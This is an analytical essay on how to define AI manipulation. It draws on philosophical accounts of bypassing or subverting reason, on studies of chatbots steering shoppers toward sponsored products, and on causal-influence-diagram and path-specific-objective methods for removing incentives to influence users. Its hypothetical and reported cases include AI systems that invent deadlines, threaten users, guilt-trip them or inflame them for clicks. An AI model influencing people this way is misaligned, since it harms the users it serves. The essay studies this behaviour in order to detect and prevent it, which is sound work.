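# Formal definitions of AI manipulation and the philosophical idea of bypassing reason

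## What a definition of manipulation has to do

Most writers treat manipulation as a form of influence somewhere between giving a person reasons and coercing them. Philosophers long mentioned it mainly in passing, often in medical ethics, where a patient's consent may not count if a doctor manipulated the patient into giving it. Computer scientists took up the subject later, as recommender systems and chatbots began to shape what people buy, read and believe, and they have looked for definitions they can model or measure. Neither group has agreed on a definition, and the proposed ones differ on which ordinary cases count as manipulation.

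Suppose an online store's AI shopping assistant is talking to a user who has looked at the same winter coat for twenty minutes and cannot decide. In one version, the assistant points out that the coat is waterproof, that the cheaper one she liked is not, and that she mentioned moving to a rainy city. All of this is true and she can check it, and she buys the coat. In another version, the assistant falsely tells her that two coats are left and that the price goes up at midnight, and she hurries to buy one. In the last version, her account with the store also holds years of family photographs. The assistant tells her that the store will delete them unless she orders tonight, and she buys the coat.

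The user is the target, meaning the person being influenced, and the assistant is the persuader, whichever method it uses. The waterproof coat is a case of rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering someone reasons that they can think about and evaluate. The photographs are a case of coercion, which the same paper describes as narrowing a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it more simply as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Coercion does not impair the target's reasoning, and the threat succeeds because she understands it.

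The invented deadline fits neither description. It gave her no reason that would hold up if she checked it, and it took away none of her options, since she could have closed the page. It worked by impairing the way she made the decision. Most writers would call that manipulation, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether such influence bypasses a person's reasoning or corrupts it.

Many researchers use "persuasion" for the whole family of influences. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed and colleagues, uses it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, so the full phrase "rational persuasion" is clearer when only that kind is meant. Different kinds of influence also occur together. A single message can contain a true claim about waterproofing and a false one about stock, and a threat may work better with an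 argument that helps the target rationalise giving in. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that influence one another, discusses this combination of threat and argument. The labels therefore apply to particular parts of a conversation more than to the whole of it.

Shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research feature are already in use (Guo, Xu and Zhang 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*), and the evidence on what such systems can do does not fit neatly into the three versions above. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the products in a large catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, about what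 chance would give. With a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any steering.

Whether this was manipulation depends on the definition. The chatbots made no threats and rarely fabricated anything outright. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the rival books and describing them flatly. When offered a dollar in place of the book, participants who had met the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else, and only about 5% changed their minds after learning the truth. Most of these conversations would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires false statements, but most probably would under one that requires hidden influence. A definition that requires harm would be hard to meet, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and so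 were no worse on average than the rest.

### Why researchers want a definition they can check

A court can ask what a salesman intended when he invented a deadline, but the same question about software may have no answer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on manipulation that no designer intended. It describes how a system could learn to manipulate by imitating human text that contains manipulative behaviour, or by training on clicks, approval or watch time, which manipulation can raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) has a similar example, in which an algorithm tries out variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. Such an algorithm could easily arrive at a false deadline without anybody having chosen it. If manipulation requires an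 intention and the algorithm has none, then either nothing manipulative happened or the definition needs revising.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early attempt by Kenton and colleagues to define manipulation for language models, leaves intent out of the definition. Their reason is that intent is difficult to ascribe to existing systems and may stay difficult to ascribe to future ones.

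The target's mind is not much easier to read. Most of the book buyers noticed nothing, so their reports would be a poor guide to what had been done to them. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can itself incline them to say yes. Developers also want to test a model before release, when it has not yet influenced any customers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, points out that the model's behaviour is what testers can reliably capture at that stage.

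Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and sorted their ingredients along four axes.

- Incentives: a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training.
- Intent: a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective.
- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
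- Harm is the extent to which the system's behaviour leaves the person worse off.

The scheme sets out possible definitions without choosing one. A theorist can require all four axes, or two, or treat one as a matter of degree. Some considerations have no axis of their own, including the exploitation of a person's decision-making vulnerabilities, which Susser and colleagues build into their definition of manipulation, and the philosophers' central question of what the influence does to the target's reasoning.

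No combination has prevailed so far. The July 2026 survey *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish manipulation from helpful support and legitimate persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as hard to draw, and its section on manipulation therefore covers some influence that readers might regard as neutral or even beneficial.

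### Testing a definition on cases

The standard way to judge a definition is to test it on examples where people are fairly confident of the answer. A definition can fail by counting something as manipulation that on reflection is not (a false alarm) or by leaving out real manipulation (a missed case).

A crude definition of manipulation as getting someone to act by telling them something false would both raise false alarms and miss real cases. If the shopping assistant relies on a warehouse database that is a day out of date, it may make a sale by wrongly warning that two coats are left. This is an honest error, but the definition counts it as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give a good example of a missed case. If I want to keep you off a plane, I can tell you about recent plane crashes that really happened. Fixing one of these failures tends to expose the definition to the other.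 If we add "or by true statements that mislead", we then have to specify which true statements mislead.

The method depends on how confident we are about the examples, and that varies. Kenton and colleagues list playing on a person's fears among the tactics that might count as manipulative, then concede that it might not count if what the person wants to do is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that a well-supported theory could lead people to revise their judgments about particular tactics. It also describes philosophers who doubt that a definition exists. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with instances that resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees and no sharp boundary. If that is right, a single counterexample refutes a claim to have found necessary and sufficient conditions, but it need not discredit a rule of thumb. Cass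 Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify what governments should regulate.

How much a counterexample matters also depends on what the definition is for. A developer might use one to screen for behaviour that deserves a closer look. Kenton and colleagues made their definition broad on purpose, from what they call a "safety/security mindset", because they would rather know about a behaviour even when it benefits the human. They acknowledge that it covers stories that play on the emotions and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. These counterexamples are tolerable in screening because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of somebody's time.

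The other job is judging whether somebody was wronged, and the same definition would be far too inaccurate for that. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, and a definition catches 95% of those along with 5% of the innocent ones. Over a million conversations, it flags 950 manipulative ones and 49,950 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. A review team with enough staff can work through that list, but nobody could fairly punish a company based on it.

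Consumer law shows what a definition for verdicts can look like. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 divides unfair selling into misleading practices, where the false midnight deadline would belong, and aggressive ones, which include coercion. Courts or regulators can order a trader to stop without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence, so even a verdict need not depend on the trader's state of mind. The directive limits false alarms in other ways. A misleading practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to make a purchase decision they would not otherwise have made, and ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody takes literally remains legitimate. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026)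 lists false claims that a product is almost sold out among the practices it would ban. The proposal is not yet law, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

### What manipulation is, and whether it is wrong

Most philosophers don't build wrongness into the definition of manipulation, the way "murder" means wrongful killing, even though calling something manipulation usually sounds like an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation immoral, and why?). Its hardest example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. This looks like manipulation and also looks justified, but if manipulation were wrongful by definition,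 we would have to give up one of those judgments. Allen Wood adds that moral reasoning should point to facts about a situation that count for or against an act, and using a word that already contains the verdict doesn't identify such a fact.

Some of the AI literature follows the same order. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a taxonomy that first classifies whether something is manipulation and only then whether it is right or wrong. Akbulut and colleagues follow this order only in part. They hold that manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the target's own deliberation, but does "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does, to that person's detriment.

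The two questions still constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then dressing well for a job interview is wrong. A good suit can influence the interviewer, but it is little evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. To avoid this conclusion, we must either narrow the definition or accept that manipulation is not always wrong.

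### Some terms from economics and machine learning

Reward is the score that a system receives during training, and training adjusts the system so as to raise it. Utility, in the economist's sense, is a measure of how well an outcome serves somebody's preferences. The store might give its assistant one point of reward for each sale, while the user's utility depends on whether the coat keeps her dry and was worth the money. Much of the worry about AI manipulation lives in that gap. (Confusingly, modellers also use "utility" for whatever quantity the system itself pursues, so it matters whose utility is meant.)

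A prior belief is how likely a person thinks something is before a piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior belief is how likely they think it afterwards. Say the user starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the coat will sell out overnight. An honest assistant shows a low-stock warning before 90% of the nights when a coat sells out and before 10% of the nights when it does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, her posterior after a warning should be

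(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

If the assistant shows the warning to every hesitant customer regardless of stock, the warning carries no information and the customer's posterior should stay at 0.20. A customer who mistakes this assistant for the first one will end up at 0.69 and hurry, because she reasons correctly from a false belief about the assistant.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or changing the economic incentives. The usual example is putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues think this example is plausibly manipulative but may still be justified.

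Many nudges rely on a framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same fact lead to different choices. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Both phrases support the same posterior belief about the risk, so a model that tracks only what people have been told about the odds would not distinguish them. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door.

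## What it means to bypass or undermine reason

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as subverting or bypassing another person's rational or moral capacities to get some result. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, judges that this is still the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart. Bypassing reason means influencing a person without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons, while subverting reason means engaging that capacity but preventing it from working properly.

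Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that increasingly broad readings of the formula each fail. He starts from a modest list of capacities: people can revise their beliefs by ordinary logic, compare options against their beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values when they learn something new, and act on their own judgment about what they have most reason to do. A persuader can disable one of these capacities without affecting the others.

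### Total bypass

The familiar example of bypassing reason is a subliminal advertisement, which flashes by too quickly for anyone to notice and leaves the audience wanting a Coke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people wildly exaggerate what subliminal messages and hypnosis can do, but an advertisement that did work this way would be a clear case of manipulation. Philosophers writing about free will have invented purer cases. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who can determine another man's choices by controlling events in his brain. In Alfred Mele's example, a dean wants a professor named Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into doing so and remove the values that had held her back.

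If manipulation had to bypass reason in this way, there would be very little of it. In Gorin's counterexample, Election, a candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical that God exists, but he regularly quotes Scripture in public so that these voters will take him for one of their own. He seems to be manipulating them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning. The voters have to notice the quotations, infer that Jones shares their outlook, and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

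The shopping assistant's false midnight deadline works in the same way, since the customer has to understand the claim and infer that waiting will cost her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry opens with ten everyday tactics, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging, and finds that none of them completely bypasses the target's deliberation. (Accounts that count any influence the target fails to notice set a lower bar, but they struggle with tactics that everybody notices.)

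### Three readings of subversion

Gorin first tries reading subversion as active interference, in which a manipulator directly produces psychological states that are incompatible with the proper working of the target's rational capacities. Theater, a case he takes from the philosopher Eric Cave, fits this reading well. A friend has grudgingly agreed to go with you to the opening of a play. Halfway there, the friend sets off your compulsion to check the stove so that you turn back and you both miss the play. You had already decided what you had most reason to do, and the compulsion stopped you from doing it.

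In Legislation, officials want a bill that will tighten their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the bill as a security measure. Frightened citizens tend to give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so the officials are interfering with how citizens compare their options.

Futile Treatment is a counterexample to this reading. Ms. Jackson is ninety, probably has no more than six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that will not kill her. Her doctor, Dr. Rasmussin, does not intend to provide it, because a younger or healthier patient would benefit more from the same scarce resources. To avoid hurting her by saying so, the doctor relies on the framing effect and truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment. Ms. Jackson decides that the treatment is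 too risky and "refuses" it. In Gorin's view, the doctor manipulated her by using an existing flaw in her reasoning, without putting her into any state that prevented her from deliberating.

That contrast is somewhat weaker than Gorin suggests. The compulsion in Theater also already existed, and hearing about deaths may well have frightened Ms. Jackson. But some biases seem to work without putting the person in a disabling state. Cohen mentions a persuader who lists their preferred option first (or last) because they know that order affects choice.

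Gorin's next move is to stop asking who caused the malfunction and to ask what the rational capacities are for. On the narrow purpose reading, a manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a process that keeps those capacities from fulfilling their function, which is to help the person achieve her own ends, given the beliefs, values and preferences she has. Ms. Jackson wants anything that might improve her health or lengthen her life. Suppose she rates being cured at 1, living on untreated at 0.6 and dying from the treatment at 0. If everyone who survives the treatment is cured, its expected value to her is

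0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

whichever way the doctor words the odds. By her own standards she should accept, and the wording led her to refuse.

Gorin gives two counterexamples. A doctor might use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her considered judgment. A man who stands to inherit might give his devout cousin excellent arguments against God's existence, expecting the cousin to conclude that life is no longer worth living. Gorin regards both as manipulation, yet neither target acts against their considered values.

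If the capacities work properly whenever a person chooses well by her current beliefs, the narrow reading also doesn't count plain lies as bypassing or undermining reason. A customer who trusts the shopping assistant is right, given what she now believes, to hurry before midnight. The voters in Election also reason well from what they believe about Jones.

The wide purpose reading deals with this by setting a stricter standard, on which the rational capacities function to guide a person toward behaviour supported by whatever reasons there are, including reasons she has never thought of. If the price is not going up, she has no reason to hurry, even if she believes it is. Gorin also rejects this reading, using cases in which the persuader offers only good reasons, such as a would-be liar who gives sound advice for two months to earn trust. He concludes that manipulation need not bypass or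 subvert reason in any of these senses.

### When every non-rational influence counts

The definitions discussed so far miss some cases of manipulation. A broader definition, which counts any influence that works through something other than reasons, is meant to include them all, but it also includes many influences that are not manipulative.

A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may put off a smoker who has read the statistics, even though they learn nothing new from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that graphic warnings of this kind are not obviously manipulative. Appeals to the Golden Rule often work similarly, since asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do can change how they feel without adding to what they know. Other influences of this kind include wearing a suit to a job interview, smiling at a clerk and,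 in one of Cohen's examples, giving a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder.

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) takes the objection further with an argument about language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, and the listener works out which from the speaker's tone. If tone counts as bypassing reason because it is not an argument, then all language is manipulation. Cohen describes rational persuasion and other kinds of influence as often being aspects of the same act. For example, a doctor who explains a diagnosis gently is using both.

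A defender might reply that emotional appeals can be rational, since fear seems a reasonable response to lung disease. The warning on a cigarette packet would then not count as manipulation. But we would need a way to tell rational emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

The narrow purpose reading works better for the cigarette packet than one might expect. If a smoker wants to quit and keeps failing, the photograph helps them do what they already judge best. But the same photograph might subvert the reasoning of a smoker who has calmly weighed the risk and decided that the pleasure is worth it. This result isn't absurd, but it means nobody can classify the warning without knowing something about the smoker.

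### Faulty mental states, bad reasons and mistakes

Several philosophers also think manipulation works against reason, but they locate the damage in what the target ends up believing, wanting or feeling. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it is relevant. Desires should follow the person's judgment about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

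The trickery account is a family of philosophical views on which manipulation means causing someone to have a faulty mental state, one that fails the standard that applies to it. The account covers cases that involve no argument. In one story, B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They had given him a desire that did not correspond to any of his beliefs.

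On Noggle's view, a cigarette packet designed to frighten smokers is innocent if its designers wanted smokers to be about as afraid as they thought the danger warranted, and manipulative if they wanted more fear than that. His own example of innocent persuasion is a vivid description of starving children, offered sincerely so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight. The test is whether the persuader intends to move someone toward or away from the response the persuader thinks is right. Noggle infers that no fixed list of techniques could define manipulation, because the same conditioning might be behaviour therapy in one setting and brainwashing in another.

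The standard in this account is the persuader's own view of what the target should believe or feel. Noggle chooses this standard because it makes manipulation parallel to lying, in which a speaker says what he himself believes is false, and because it means people can tell when they are manipulating someone. It also implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, which many readers will dislike. Noggle accepts this implication and replies that racism is a different vice.

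Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the mental state must actually be faulty. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her 2014 definition resembles Noggle's, but adds that the target falls short in ways that are typically or probably not in their self-interest.

Claudia Mills (1995) argues that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin would amend this to include a persuader who exploits a bad reason that the target already mistakes for a good one. Cohen, borrowing from Maimonides, offers a counterexample to any account of this kind. A teacher may have to give beginners an inaccurate version of a difficult theorem before they can understand the accurate one. Such accounts would count this as manipulation, though we would not normally call it that.

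Guilt-tripping and nagging help distinguish these accounts. Suppose a mother makes her son feel terrible about missing one Sunday lunch after he came to the last ten, and a teenager asks for a new phone at every meal for a month. Both look like manipulation, and it is clear what the mother and the teenager want.

The guilt trip is fairly easy to explain as manipulation. The son's guilt is out of proportion, so Noggle and Barnhill can call it faulty, and Mills can call it a bad reason passed off as a good one. If the mother sincerely believes that he owes her every Sunday, however, Noggle's 1996 account doesn't count her as manipulative, just as it doesn't count people who sulk because they think they deserve the attention. The nagging is harder to explain, because the parents need not believe anything false and irritation is an appropriate response to a ninetieth request. The teenager also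 stopped giving reasons weeks ago, so there is no bad reason being passed off as a good one.

Another view fits nagging much better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) treated manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor would otherwise be upset. But pressure does not explain Ms. Jackson's decision, and the amount of pressure does not reliably separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, though only the threat is coercive. Several philosophers have therefore said that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but this does not explain why one word covers both.

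Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) proposes the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. For example, parents under pressure from a teenager who keeps asking for a phone may buy it to stop the asking, even though they still think it's a bad idea.

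However, giving in can be sensible. Cohen uses Barnhill's example of a couple discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want. The other calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. This looks like manipulation, even though the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing the children.

Noggle's other work suggests a reply. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes the target's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the circumstances. In 1996 he compared the first to riding a horse and the second to herding cattle, and set the second aside. If the camping trip is a case of situational manipulation, it does not refute an account of psychological manipulation. But nagging can be situational too. Parents who calculate that a month of peace is worth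 the price of a phone have made no mistake, while parents who give in against their better judgment have, even though the teenager may have behaved in exactly the same way toward both.

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. A guilt trip can therefore be manipulative even when it leads someone to do the right thing. For example, a son may have good reason to visit his mother because she is lonely. If she gets him to go only to escape guilt, the visit can still be a product of manipulation.

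Nagging would count as manipulation if it keeps the parents from weighing the phone's merits. But their wish for quiet is also a reason, and we would need to know how much weight it should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this worry more generally. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and an account like Renzo's has to specify which ones the manipulator interferes with. Gorin's narrow and wide readings differed on much the same question.

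### Whether there is a definition to find

Attempts to find a single defining feature of manipulation may keep failing because there isn't one. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" shows "combinatorial vagueness". It is connected to deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and interference with rational deliberation, among other things, but none of these is necessary or sufficient.

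Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, gives ten criteria for his cluster view, and bypassing or subverting rational control is only one of them. Others include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and influencing someone where they would hardly expect it.

Cohen supports this view partly with counterexamples in both directions. In one, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money just when the father has his hand in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives in line with his own values and without any faulty belief or emotion, but Cohen still calls the beggar's request manipulation. He also counts it as manipulation when someone presents a valid proof expecting the listener to get lost and be too embarrassed to admit it.

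People can also form badly supported beliefs without being manipulated, as when a couple on a bad date offer each other careless arguments to fill the silence. Cohen concludes that neither the process of an influence nor its outcome determines whether it is manipulation, and that people use something like perception to recognise which combinations of criteria count.

Some readers may reject these verdicts and think that the beggar is merely good at choosing his moment. Cohen expects some disagreement about examples. Relying so heavily on perception also makes the theory difficult to refute, because trained intuition decides the hard cases. The dispute is ongoing. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with four other philosophers due to comment in March 2027.

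If Cohen is right, no formula built from the ten criteria would reproduce the concept exactly, because what each criterion contributes depends on the context. In one of his examples, whether an adviser's ulterior motive makes good advice manipulative depends partly on whether the target asked for the advice, and nothing in the definition he is testing indicates that this matters. His view probably doesn't rule out a formal measure, since a developer could still train a classifier on conversations that people have labelled and use its scores to measure resemblance to clear cases. Any disagreements among the labellers would affect those scores.

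Barnhill has suggested that applied ethicists instead identify the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation, then ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable. A tester who followed this advice could measure false claims or undeserved guilt without deciding whether to call them "manipulation".

### What a formal definition would have to capture

A formal definition has to use one of these readings, because each requires different information about the target. Total bypass requires the least, only some indication of whether the target's deliberation played any part, but it would not count the false deadline, or almost anything else a chatbot might say, as manipulation. A rule that flags any change of choice without a change of information would flag Dr. Rasmussin, but also every effective photograph on a cigarette packet.

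To tell those two apart, the model needs a standard for deciding well, so that it can represent whether an influence moved the person toward or away from that standard. The most workable standard seems to lie between Gorin's narrow and wide readings, and combines the target's own values with the actual facts. By this standard, the hurried coat buyer, Ms. Jackson, the theatregoer who turns back, and any voters who would have rejected Jones if they had known his real views have all moved away from the choice they should have made, while the smoker who wants to quit has moved toward it. Part of this can be checked without knowing what anyone was thinking, since a store's records can show whether a deadline was real.

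Emotions are much harder to model. According to Noggle, deciding whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger requires knowing how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. An objective standard would remove the need to know the first of these, but the modeller would then have to determine how much anger the situation warrants, and no records show that.

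By this standard, there is also nothing wrong with the camping trip, because the reluctant parent chose well in circumstances that somebody else had arranged. To cover that kind of pressure, a definition would have to include the persuader's reason for changing the circumstances. The parents who bought the phone against their better judgment pose a different problem, since the model has to represent what they judged best separately from what they did. A model that infers people's values directly from their choices would treat buying the phone as what they wanted.

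## Incentives, and sound arguments from an interested persuader

Developers need facts about a person's mind to say whether a message bypassed or subverted that person's reasoning, but they seldom have those facts. They know much more about their own systems, including which outcomes are rewarded in training. Several formal proposals therefore start with whether the system has an incentive to change what people believe or want.

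### Reading an incentive off a diagram

The standard tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the utility that training increases. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict what a well-trained system would try to influence. Most arrows show that one thing directly affects another, but an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe before it decides.

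Their example is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because the user likes some posts more than others, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want a feed that suits the user's interests, but the system could also raise its click rate by showing posts that stir people up, because emotional users may be easier to predict.

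A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decisions can affect its utility through that variable. The test for one is whether the diagram's arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test of the graph alone can do better, at least for diagrams with a single decision. There is no incentive without such a path, and whenever there is a path, some set of numbers that fits the graph will produce an incentive. In the recommender's diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie on such a path. Her original opinions don't, because the system cannot change them, even if it would gain from doing so.

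Now take a maths tutor that earns reward when pupils score well on a quiz, and a sales bot that earns reward when customers buy. Their diagrams look like this:

- tutor's explanation → pupil's belief about fractions → quiz score
- bot's message → customer's belief about the coat → purchase

Each system has an instrumental control incentive on somebody's beliefs, and apart from the labels the two diagrams are identical.

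The definition behind the test gives the same result in numbers. It compares the expected utility of the best policy with what the utility would be if one variable, X, took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while everything else stayed as it was. The system has an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[utility, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[utility].

Suppose 80% of pupils understand how to add fractions after the tutor explains it, but only 30% do if the tutor just repeats the question. Pupils who understand get the quiz question right 90% of the time, and the others 10%. Explaining gives an expected score of

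0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the tutor explained but the pupils' beliefs stayed where a bare repetition would have left them, the expected score would be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The two differ, so the tutor has an incentive to change what pupils believe. For the sales bot, suppose 80% of hesitant customers believe the coat is about to sell out if they get a false warning, and 30% believe it without one. Suppose also that 90% of those who believe it buy the coat, and 10% of the rest do. The calculation is then the same as for the tutor.

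My diagrams leave out a real difference between the tutor and the sales bot. A quiz score depends on whether the pupil's belief is true, so a fuller diagram of the tutor would have an arrow from the facts about fractions to the score. The sales bot's diagram would have no arrow from the store's actual stock to the purchase, because people buy based on what they believe, though the store could add something like it by deducting reward for coats that customers return. This difference probably explains why the tutor seems the safer product. But it is a difference between two jobs, and we usually want to assess a particular message. The bot's true remark about waterproofing and its false deadline both lead to the same reward through the customer's beliefs.

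The diagrams have other limits. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show the relative strength of incentives, and that the modeller has to know what causes what. Carroll and colleagues add that it may be unclear what the nodes should be, since a person's preferences and beliefs aren't neatly separated. They also point out that the time horizon matters, because a recommender can't get anyone addicted with one post, but a system rewarded over many steps in training could do so gradually.

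### A definition that starts from benefit

*Alignment of Language Agents* combines the system's benefit with the philosophers' criteria. On its definition, a language system's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the system and then responds in a way that benefits it, as a result of at least one of these causes:

- the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
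- the human adopted a faulty mental state;
- the human is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost on them for not doing what it says.

Philosophers who write about human manipulators mostly don't include a benefit clause in their definitions, partly because it is often unclear what counts as a benefit to a person. But developers of a language system often have its objective function, so they can check whether the human's response raised the function's value. Kenton and colleagues include the clause to distinguish manipulation that the objective encourages from manipulation that happens by mistake.

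The three causes separate the tutor from the sales bot, which the diagram could not do. The tutor benefits when a pupil learns to add fractions, but the pupil has thought the matter through and reached a true belief, so the tutor is not manipulating anyone. The sales bot's false deadline counts as manipulation because the bot benefits through a false belief. A chatbot that nags also counts, provided the nagging is a cost, a case the trickery accounts could not cover. The threat to delete a customer's photographs counts too, because it is a form of pressure, so the definition does not separate manipulation from coercion.

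The definition also produces false alarms. An app might earn reward for each day its users go without a cigarette, and show them a picture of a diseased lung. If the picture bypasses deliberation, the app is manipulative under the definition, even though its users downloaded it to help them quit. Kenton and colleagues accept results like this for the sake of safety screening. They also suggest that some entertainment might no longer count as manipulative if the system made clear that it was telling a story.

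That defence works well for the three causes but less well for the benefit clause. Consider a companion chatbot that learned guilt-tripping from novels and gains nothing when a lonely user stays up late to talk to it. Because the system doesn't benefit, the definition doesn't count the guilt trip as manipulation, though someone screening for safety would surely want to know about it. Carroll and colleagues make a related criticism. When a model imitates manipulative text from the internet, the problem comes from the training data, so a developer who looks only at the objective function will not find it.

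The clause also fails to exclude mistakes. The shopping assistant's honest error about stock, based on an out-of-date database, meets every condition, since the customer forms a false belief, buys the coat and earns the assistant its reward. The definition checks whether the response benefited the system, but it should check whether the system gave that response because of the prospect of benefit.

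### Taking the incentive away

Some researchers would rather build systems that have no incentive to influence certain things about people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe specifying which preferences users ought to have as an unenviable task. They would rather a system had no systematic incentive to change preferences than an incentive to instil the right ones. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

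Their method rewards a system only for effects that do not run through the delicate part. The developer picks a default action and works out what state the user would have been in after it. Training then scores every other action as though the user were in that state. A recommender still gets credit for finding posts that the user would have clicked anyway, but if a post makes her angrier, it gets no credit for the extra clicks her anger causes. For their own example, Everitt and colleagues similarly propose rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original tastes. This works only if the model's predictions exclude the effects of what she has read since.

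If we applied this to the maths tutor and treated the pupils' beliefs as delicate, every lesson would get the same score, 0.34, because the calculation fixes those beliefs at what they would have been if the tutor had only repeated the question. The tutor would then have no incentive to teach. A definition that counted all incentivised influence on beliefs as manipulation would therefore wrongly classify every teacher who is paid by results as manipulative.

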